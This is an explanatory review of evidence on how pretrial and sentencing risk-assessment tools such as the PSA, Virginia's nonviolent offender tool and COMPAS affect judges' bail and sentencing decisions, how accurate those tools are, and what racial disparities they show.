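Time in jail didn't change, even though many high-scoring defendants received cash bail. Some of them could presumably pay $500 or less, and greater leniency towards low-scoring defendants may have offset the added jail time for those who couldn't.

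The PSA may also have affected men and women differently in the first-year data. Among women, 79% received a signature bond without the PSA and 84% with it, while among men the figures were 74% without it and 72% with it. Imai, Jiang and their co-authors call the evidence of a gender difference suggestive. The data include only 400 women, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, also helped pay for this research. The funder's influence is less of a concern than usual because the tool's results were disappointing.

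### Did the judges make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the PSA helped judges match the decision to the defendant in the first-year cases. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have attended court and avoided a new arrest on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant missed court or was arrested again.

Nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a lender that had the same problem. The company knew which borrowers had defaulted, but not whether the applicants it had turned away would have repaid.

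Random assignment offers a way around this. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a mistake. So if judges with the PSA correctly gave signature bonds to one more person in every hundred, they must also have set unnecessary cash bail for one fewer. The researchers can infer this without knowing which of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble.

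The first-year counts in Imai and colleagues' Dane County paper show how this works for new arrests.

| Result | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 percentage points, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Together, these changes imply that the PSA reduced mistakes by about 1.7 points (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). But the standard error is 3.7 points, so the PSA could easily have had no effect or increased mistakes.

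Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. They found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. Judges who had the printout also did not become clearly better at knowing when to override it.

The researchers also looked for types of cases in which the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when both main scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This rule would have reduced mistakes about new arrests by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

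### Two explanations

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement, and describe both as their best current guess.

One possible explanation is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. If people who score 5 and 2 behave much the same, a judge gains little by treating them differently. But high-scoring people may have spent less time out of jail, leaving them fewer chances to miss court or be arrested, and judges may have released the most reliable of them. Either would make the score look less accurate than it was.

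The other explanation is that bail itself did little. The researchers estimated that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, a small cash bail.

The PSA led judges to set cash bail for about 13 more of every 100 people with a score of 5. If bail deterred 5% of those 13 from misconduct, the change would have prevented misconduct by only about 0.65 people per 100, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

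Danser and colleagues add that if bail has so little effect, even a much stronger risk score could not have helped. This is nearly right, because a better forecast of who will be arrested would not have helped much when bail would not have stopped most of those people. A tool that could identify the 5% whom bail does deter would be valuable, since 5 in every 100 is a sizeable part of an arrest rate of 27%, but risk scores are not designed to do this.

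### Utah's paper decisions

The Utah trial covered four counties, where judges made the first decision on bail without a hearing. A judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. In a random half of cases, the file also contained the PSA. There were no lawyers to argue about the score, and defendants could not know whether the judge had seen it.

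The study by Imai and colleagues covers 9,855 first arrests. Its table gives each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of all cases in the group, so the rate at which judges followed the PSA has to be calculated. In the group where judges were not shown the PSA, it would have recommended release on recognizance (ROR) in 66.0% of cases. Judges granted ROR in 13.3% of all cases in the group, in agreement with the PSA, and set cash bail in the other 52.7%. They therefore granted ROR in 13.3 out of 66.0, or about 20%, of the cases where the PSA would have recommended it. The rates below are calculated the same way.

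| Cases | Judge granted ROR without the PSA | Judge granted ROR with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| PSA recommended ROR | 20% | 28% |
| PSA did not recommend ROR | 15% | 16% |

The rise of 5.3 percentage points is more than six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Easier cases can't explain it either, because the group with the PSA had slightly fewer recommendations for ROR. Nearly all the change came in cases where the PSA recommended ROR.

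Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One such effect was in Utah, where judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) granted release on recognizance (ROR) to about one more defendant in every 19, an increase of nearly 30% on the rate without the PSA. Those judges still rejected most of the PSA's recommendations for ROR.

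The PSA moved decisions in different directions in the two places because Dane County's judges had been more lenient than the PSA system and Utah's had been much stricter. Agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48% in Utah, about as much as in Dane County, counting any decision other than ROR as agreement when the PSA did not recommend ROR. A county that wants to know whether the PSA will increase releases should first compare its judges' current decisions with what its own framework would recommend.

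More releases did not clearly lead to more crime. Over two years, the overall rearrest rate was 16.3% without the PSA and 17.1% with it, combining the rates that Imai and colleagues report for each type of case. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the data can't rule out a rise of about two points.

### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of bail

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. To show why this matters, Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types, according to what each would do with bail and without it.

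| Type | New arrest after ROR? | New arrest after cash bail? | What cash bail does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Imposes a burden for no benefit |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents an arrest |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Leads to an arrest |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Doesn't prevent an arrest |

A perfect risk score would give safe and backlash defendants the same low number, because neither type would be arrested after ROR. It would give preventable and hopeless defendants the same high number, because both types would be. A court that set bail for everyone with a high score could therefore judge their risk correctly but prevent very few arrests, if most of them were the hopeless type, who would be arrested even with bail set.

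Two groups of defendants can have the same average risk score but differ in how many arrests bail would prevent. For example, each group might have 100 people, 40 of whom would be arrested again if released on their own recognisance (ROR). In the first group, 35 of those 40 would be arrested again even if bail were set, and 5 would not. In the second, 10 would be arrested again even with bail, and 30 would not. If nobody in either group would be arrested again only because bail was set, setting bail for everyone would prevent 5 arrests in the first group and 30 in the second.

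The estimated 5% of people in Dane County whom bail deterred are the "preventable" type. If that estimate is right, most of the people there whom a good risk score would flag are "hopeless", which means only that cash bail would not stop them from being arrested again. A text reminder, drug treatment or a place to live might still work.

Cash bail may also make some defendants more likely to offend after release, because those who can't pay may lose a job or a home while in jail. This may happen even to defendants with low risk scores, and a judge can't tell from the score whether bail would have this effect.

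The effect of bail is hard to predict because, even after a case ends, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved under the other decision. The most direct solution would be to set bail at random, but few courts would accept that. Imai and colleagues instead compared similar defendants who received different decisions. This method normally carries a serious risk of error, because a judge may have seen something at the hearing that the researchers didn't. In Utah, judges made the decisions on paper and the researchers had the same files, including the officers' accounts of the arrests, so the comparison is more believable there than it would be in Dane County.

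The analysis compared decisions made with and without the PSA overall, and did not estimate how many defendants belonged to each type. Which decisions were better depended on how much weight one gives to different harms. The more harmful one considers cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which the decisions made with the PSA were better, because they were more lenient. Under other assumptions, the data don't clearly favour either.

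This qualifies the finding from Dane County, where judges gave as many signature bonds with the PSA as without it and made about as many mistakes. It is hard to argue that the PSA improved decisions there, whatever one's values. In Utah, someone who thinks courts set cash bail far too often can reasonably say that the PSA helped.

### Habits that carry over from one case to the next

Both trials assume that a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. A judge who sees the PSA in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone the same way, but might rely on it if it came with every file.

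Suppose that in 30 of every 100 cases the tool recommends cash bail and the judge would otherwise have given a signature bond. Suppose also that the judge would follow the tool in 40% of these disagreements if shown its advice in half of all cases, as in the trial, but in 60% if shown it in every case. The score would then change 12 of every 100 decisions in which the judge saw it during the trial, and 18 of every 100 after full adoption. The trial would therefore have underestimated the effect by a third.

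A trial that shows the score in half of cases could also overestimate its effect. A judge who can follow only a limited number of warnings about high-risk defendants might pay less attention to each one if the warnings came every day. Judges might also learn from the printout which facts to look for, such as recent missed hearings, and then look for them in cases without one. That would make the two groups of decisions more alike, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's influence.

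The Dane County researchers had tested whether seeing the PSA in earlier cases affected a judge's later decisions, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the habit they have in mind. The test shuffled the order of the cases, but the habit would depend on how often the judge sees the PSA overall, which is about half the time in any order.

They also ran simulations with the trial's data, assigning the cases to imaginary judges who saw scores more or less often. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. Because the imaginary judges behaved as Raji and Liu's theory assumes, the simulations show how wrong a trial could be if the theory is true, but they provide no evidence that Dane County's commissioners behaved that way.

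The Dane County trial's other weakness is that few people made the decisions, with Commissioner Jason Hanson conducting most of the hearings. Thousands of cases give a precise estimate of how the PSA affected him and a few colleagues, but not of how it would affect judges elsewhere, who differ widely in how often they follow such tools. Utah's trial helps with this because it covered four counties, though it left out people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read.

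Raji and Liu recommend trials that randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges nearly always see the score and others rarely or never do. Such trials would show what happens when a score becomes routine, but they would need many more judges than Dane County has. If one of two commissioners always saw the PSA and the other never did, nobody could separate the score's effect from differences between the commissioners.

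## What judges do with risk scores at sentencing

The trials in Dane County and Utah tested scores at bail, but the most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, where courts across the state have used a points table in drug, theft and fraud cases since July 2002. Nobody randomised which judges saw the result, but the table has a sharp cutoff, and people who score just above it are much like those just below. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used that cutoff to estimate how much the tool changed sentences.

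### Virginia's checkbox

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and chose risk assessment to select them. A new sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and gave points for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years.

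The version that went statewide used the type of offence, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. The commission later dropped employment and marital status.

The tool applies only to people with no violent convictions for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. The commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-risk quarter would fall below it. For people below the cutoff, the probation officer or prosecutor who fills in the worksheets ticks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the guideline sentence. The judge might then replace prison with probation or a shorter term in jail, or replace jail with probation. To see the score itself, the judge has to look through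 the worksheets.

Virginia judges must give written reasons when they depart from the guidelines. If the box recommending an alternative sentence is ticked, both the alternative and the original jail or prison term comply with the guidelines, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

### Either side of the cutoff

Defendants with a ticked box have shorter criminal records and would get lighter sentences anyway, so Stevenson and Doleac looked for a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. The method works only if nobody adjusts the points to move a defendant across the cutoff. They found no sign of this, since age, race, recent convictions and guideline sentences did not jump there.

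People just above the risk score cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, put the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, in a group whose average sentence was about 11 months. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from a few days to more than three months, so the tool affected sentences near the cutoff, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

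Judges gave an alternative sentence in 44% of cases where the tool recommended one and 16% of cases where it did not. Much of that 28-point gap presumably comes from differences between the defendants. The figures also include jail terms given in place of prison as alternatives, so the gap isn't directly comparable with the 6-point effect on whether defendants went to jail or prison at all.

Risk scores may affect sentences partly by influencing prosecutors. Nearly 90% of felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the risk result is available while the lawyers negotiate. A prosecutor who sees a ticked box might offer probation, and the judge might simply approve the deal. About 30% of the cases that seemed eligible had no risk assessment. Commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that assessments were more likely to be missing when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

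### Leniency for some, longer sentences for others

Virginia's risk tool could only recommend leniency, so one would expect fewer people to go to jail or prison after the state adopted it. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in eligible defendants' sentences with the change over the same years for people the tool did not cover. If sentences in both groups had fallen by a month, for example, they would not have attributed the drop to the tool.

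They found no overall reduction in incarceration or sentence length. If judges became more lenient when the box was ticked, they must have become harsher when it was left unticked. This is consistent with a separate estimate that, after the tool was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

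This is a problem for the idea, found in *Loomis* and in Virginia's own policy, that courts can use scores to spare some people prison without using them to punish others more. Virginia's judges received no advice to be harsher with anyone, but they seem to have taken the missing tick as such advice.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offences had the opposite result. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing. Yet after courts adopted the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend if the person offended again. Albright gives a similar explanation for what happened in Kentucky. The number of cases is small, and nobody tested that explanation directly.

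In the 2019 analysis, the share of eligible people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, although shifting jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime even with the same number behind bars. In one check in the *Online Appendix*, the rise was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. When Stevenson and Doleac published the study in 2024, they concluded that the tool had not detectably improved public safety or reduced incarceration.

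A likely explanation for the disappointing result is that judges were unwilling to lock up many of the people with the highest risk scores, because those people were young. Jail does not seem to have contributed by making people more likely to offend, since those just above the cutoff, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

### The same score, different sentences

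The appendix compares people who had the same risk score and guideline sentence. The percentages below are converted from its estimates, which also adjust for marriage and the other characteristics in the table.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 24% shorter |
| Woman | 11% shorter |
| Unemployed | 9% shorter |
| Black | 15% longer |

The tool counts youth and unemployment as signs of risk, but judges gave young and unemployed defendants shorter sentences than others with the same score. Judges have long regarded young people as less to blame for what they do, and may feel some sympathy for a person who steals or sells drugs while out of work, so not all of these decisions should be counted as bad forecasts.

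After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges' discretion spared many young defendants jail or prison, but it also limited how much crime the tool could prevent.

The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify. The difference was still about 13% after Stevenson and Doleac controlled for which judge heard the case and added their own risk forecast, which included race, so differences in predicted risk don't seem to explain it. Information missing from the records, such as details of the crime or the terms of a plea deal, might explain it.

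In Kentucky, judges were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in who got an alternative sentence among defendants recommended for one. Among those not recommended, judges were about three percentage points less likely to give an alternative sentence to a Black defendant than to a white defendant with a similar score and guideline sentence.

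The scores themselves also favoured white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to fall below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier jail and prison terms contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marriage.

Even so, racial gaps in sentencing did not measurably widen across the state, probably because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had scores. The estimate is imprecise and can't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this part of their analysis exploratory. The result is a reason to be cautious about urging judges to follow the tool more closely, but it doesn't prove that doing so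 would widen the gap everywhere.

### A fading effect

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years. It then shrank and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people who received an alternative sentence also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. As in Kentucky, judges may have gone back to their old habits, or they may have found the tool not very informative.

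The appendix contains simulations of what would have happened if Virginia judges had followed the recommendations. If every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If low-risk defendants facing prison had instead served 12 months in jail, it would have fallen by about 7 points. According to the 2024 article, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but would have lengthened sentences for young people.

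### What Virginia's judges said

Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports a survey of all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle felony cases. The survey ran from November 2017 to January 2018, and 85 judges replied. Of those, about eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the nonviolent tool, and about the same share thought judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing people for drug and property crimes.

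About half of the judges surveyed said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. In judging risk, about half said they gave equal weight to the tool and their own experience, while a third said they relied mainly on experience. One judge wrote of paying little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to visiting psychics.

Most judges said they considered the tool, although its effect at the cutoff had mostly disappeared years earlier. Both can be true, since a judge can read the recommendation in every case but seldom change a sentence because of it. The judges who replied may also have been more interested in the tool than those who didn't.

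Training for new judges included only two slides on the tool, in a presentation of 26. But most judges already knew about it, so more training might not change much. The judges described a more practical obstacle, which was a shortage of alternatives such as drug treatment. Seven in ten said the alternatives in their area were less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more would change their sentences. One described a 13-week wait for a first appointment with the local mental health service.

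Sentencing records give some support to judges who blame a lack of money instead of their own habits, though judges have an interest in that explanation. Garrett and Monahan found that judges used alternative sentences more often in places with more treatment for addiction and mental illness. Those places may also differ in other ways, including the kind of judge they have.

The same records show that sentences for low-risk defendants varied widely by judge. In the year to June 2016, judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of low-risk defendants, but the rate for individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%. Some of the extremes may come from judges with few cases. Nearly half of the low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence still went to jail, rather than prison.

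Six in ten judges thought a duty to give written reasons for rejecting a low-risk recommendation would lead to more alternative sentences. Two-thirds opposed it, and several complained about the extra paperwork. The judges' prediction of more alternative sentences gives modest support to reformers who favour written reasons, because it comes from the people who would have to write them.

### Pennsylvania's ignored label

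Pennsylvania's judges found their tool even less useful. In July 2020 the state introduced a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, ten years after legislators ordered one. It gives people 0 to 18 points for facts such as age, gender and past convictions, and sorts them into low, typical and high risk of another conviction within three years of release.

Judges never see the score or the category. An early design showed both, along with a chart of where the defendant stood among others, but the state's sentencing commission removed these features after receiving more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile. The final form shows "Additional Information" if the person is either low or high risk, without specifying which, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report.

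For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly looked at the tool's label, and neither could remember it ever affecting the decision to order a report. Five called the tool useless or worthless. Others didn't know where to find it on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed.

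Some judges distrusted risk scores in general, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But distrust was usually a secondary reason for not using the scores, and a slight majority of judges supported risk assessment at some stage of a case. Mainly, judges did not want to change the decision that the risk label was meant to inform. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. In the largest counties, the reports mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more to arrive, and one judge refused to keep a person in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

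Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed only 15. But those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, and some who declined said they did so because they didn't know about the tool. The commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Pennsylvania's judges do not necessarily ignore every forecast. In some counties, presentence reports include a fuller assessment from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the same family of tools that Travis County uses at bail. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the Ohio tool to the state's. Pennsylvania's label was only a suggestion to read more, whereas Virginia's tick made a lighter sentence count as compliance with the guidelines.

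### COMPAS and confinement in Broward County

COMPAS gives judges much more than a label, and one study suggests that it had a much larger effect. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues collected more than ten thousand court records from Broward County, Florida, from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, and examined whether each criminal sentence included confinement.

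After courts adopted COMPAS, defendants it rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable defendants had been before, and those it rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

Those two results can occur together. Suppose judges confined 50% of both Black and white defendants before COMPAS, and with COMPAS they confine 30% of people rated low risk and 60% of those rated high risk. If half of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants are rated low risk, the confinement rate falls to 45% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both rates are lower than before, but the rate for Black defendants is now six percentage points higher than the rate for white defendants.

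The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. Bahl and colleagues used a causal diagram, a map of which facts influence which others, to decide what to adjust for. Adjustment can account for a change in defendants' criminal records if the data include those records, but not for a new prosecution policy or a crowded jail that nobody recorded. Such unrecorded changes would more easily explain the overall fall in confinement than the difference between defendants with low and high scores. But that difference is also hard to interpret, because people in the earlier period had no COMPAS scores, and some who seem comparable on paper might have scored quite differently.

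It is also unclear whether the sentencing judges saw the scores. Larson and colleagues report that Broward County used COMPAS primarily to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. A score could still affect the sentence indirectly. If a high score leads a judge to keep someone in jail before trial, that person may later plead guilty in return for a sentence of time served, which would be recorded as confinement. A person with a low score who waits at home has served no time and may get probation.

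*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites work by Bo Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes use COMPAS in bail decisions and that those decisions affect what happens to defendants later, including whether they reoffend. The Broward result is therefore reasonable evidence that confinement changed along with COMPAS, but weaker evidence that sentencing judges followed its scores.

### The gap in Wisconsin

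There is very little direct evidence about how COMPAS scores affect sentences in Wisconsin, where *Loomis* arose. The best-known cases, those of Loomis, Zilly and Samsa, show no consistent pattern, and cases that reach an appeal court or a newspaper are unlikely to be typical.

Comparing average sentences across risk levels would not show whether the scores influence judges. If people rated high-risk received longer sentences, their criminal records might explain both their scores and their sentences. If they did not, judges might be obeying the rule in *Loomis* against using a score to decide severity, or a few low-risk people convicted of grave crimes might have raised their group's average enough to hide the score's effect.

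Virginia's method would work better: researchers could compare people who scored just above and just below the line between medium and high risk, since they are similar but get different labels. Wisconsin's 2016 switch to new norm groups could provide another test, but the Department of Corrections expected it to shift scores only slightly, and the *Loomis* ruling changed the instructions to judges less than six months later. Researchers would also need the state's help because presentence reports are confidential.

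## How well scores predict, compared with judges and across racial groups

Whether judges should follow risk scores more often depends partly on whether the scores predict better than judges do, and on whom the mistakes harm. In Broward County, COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well within the Black and white groups. But among defendants who were not arrested again, it gave medium or high scores to a far larger share of Black defendants than white defendants.

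### Ranking people by risk

Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than one who does not. Suppose a court releases five people. Police later arrest two of them, who had scores of 7 and 4, but not the other three, who had scores of 5, 3 and 2. Pairing each of the two with each of the three makes six pairs. The arrested person has the higher score in every pair except the 4 and the 5, so the AUC is five-sixths, or 0.83.

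Real tools do worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Sarah Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine tools used at sentencing, in studies of more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82.

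Larson and colleagues calculated a closely related measure for COMPAS in Broward County and got 0.66 for the ten deciles and 0.64 for the three risk bands. Northpointe had reported 0.68 in its own study and treated 0.70 as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

At 0.66, COMPAS ranks roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. *Machine Bias* opens with such a pair. Brisha Borden, one of the teenagers who took the child's bike and scooter, scored 8 and had no new charges over the next two years. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting tools. He later broke into a warehouse and went to prison for eight years. Borden is Black and Prater is white, and Angwin and colleagues present the pair as a sign of racial bias. But a tool this inaccurate would also produce many such pairs among people of the same race.

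AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool doubled everyone's stated risk, its AUC would stay the same. Calibration measures whether the stated risks are right, for example whether about 10% of the people given a 10% chance of reoffending go on to do so. Few validation studies report calibration, although judges need to know how high a person's risk is to decide whether it is too high.

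The share of correct predictions is easier to understand but can mislead when the outcome is rare. In the Broward data, about 11% of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years, so a prediction that nobody would be arrested for one would be right 89% of the time. Rarity also affects ProPublica's finding that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. A 20% rate is a poor reason to treat any one of them as violent, but it is nearly twice the overall rate, so the violence score had some predictive value.

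### Why it is hard to grade a judge

Comparing judges with risk scores is difficult because a judge may release someone for reasons unrelated to a forecast, which is called the omitted payoff problem. Another difficulty, the selective labels problem, is that courts can observe how released defendants behave but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have jailed a partly different 30. To tell which did better, researchers need to know how the people jailed only by the judge would have behaved if released. They could assume that those people would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but that assumption fails if the judge jailed them because of something missing from the records, such as a threat to a witness.

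Comparisons between judges and the algorithm can depend on what researchers assume jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that all of them would have behaved well, then that all would have missed court or been arrested again. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem by asking people to predict the behaviour of defendants whose outcomes the researchers already know. Field studies need some source of randomness, such as the assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges more or less by chance.

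### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published the best-known laboratory comparison. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, listing each defendant's age, sex, current charge and number of past offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

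*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that some commentators have used this result to argue that actuarial tools are no more accurate than ordinary people. That would matter in court because a judge may exclude expert testimony that adds nothing to common sense.

Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with and without this feedback. It also added a second task, predicting arrests for violent crime, and two sets of cases from states that used the LSI-R. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the two Broward tasks.

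| Task | COMPAS | People with feedback | People without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants had one) | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| New arrest for violence (11% had one) | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Dressel and Farid's lay participants were probably about as accurate as COMPAS largely because close to half the defendants in their data reoffended, so people who tended to predict reoffending would often be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think feedback probably explains why the participants did so well, but removing it on the original task lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Feedback helped much more when reoffending was rare. Without it, participants kept predicting too much violence, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate.

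Judges also work mostly without feedback, so they may share the participants' pessimism about violence.

Predicting that no one would commit violence would have matched the 89% for COMPAS, so a fairer test is whether people can pick out the riskiest defendants. In one of the LSI-R datasets, Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten extra facts about each person, covering subjects such as work, schooling and drug use. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who were later incarcerated again, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The half with the highest LSI-R scores included 74% of them, and the half rated riskiest by a statistical model that the researchers built from the same facts included 80%.

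The extra facts barely helped the participants. This is a bad sign for judges, who receive far more information, much of it irrelevant to risk. But the participants were online volunteers, and the descriptions they read contained only information from a form. A judge might learn something useful that no form records.

### Algorithms against bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compares bail judges with a machine learning model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Cases were assigned to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants whom only lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed,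 they tried several assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

If courts had followed the model and jailed the same number of people, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Courts could instead have used the model's better predictions to jail up to 41.9% fewer people, as mentioned earlier, but they could not have achieved both reductions in full.

"Crime" here mainly means missing court. According to a digest by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, failures to appear would fall by 24.7% and other kinds of crime by 11.1%. The smaller figure better indicates how much safer the public would be.

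The judges' mistakes were largest with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They seemed to put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants.

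The judges' inconsistency was part of the problem. The researchers trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves, presumably because it reproduced their general tendencies without the variation from one hearing to the next.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Decisions improved when an algorithm replaced judges only where they made those mistakes. When it replaced them in every case, whether decisions improved depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. This supports correcting particular errors more than following an algorithm in every case.

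Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than a risk tool when they overrode it. Their study covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and early 2020. The city's own points-based tool recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

The researchers matched release rates, so they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores. To estimate the missing outcomes, they compared misconduct under judges who released fewer of the people below a given score with misconduct under judges who released nearly all of them, then extended that trend to a judge who would release everyone.

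At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random when they overrode the algorithm. The 10% of judges who outperformed it had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The setting may have made it hard for judges to improve on the scores' predictions, because they generally decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. In a court where lawyers argue over bail, judges would have more chances to learn something useful, but also to be distracted.

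### The judges who beat the PSA

Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the opposite result in Dane County. Besides testing whether the PSA helped judges, they examined what would have happened if its recommendations had replaced the judges' decisions. They found that this would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no significant difference in the number of mistaken signature bonds.

The trial had no group of cases decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers looked at cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation. There were 284 of these among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, so the researchers know how the defendant behaved without cash bail. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how the defendant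 would have behaved on a signature bond.

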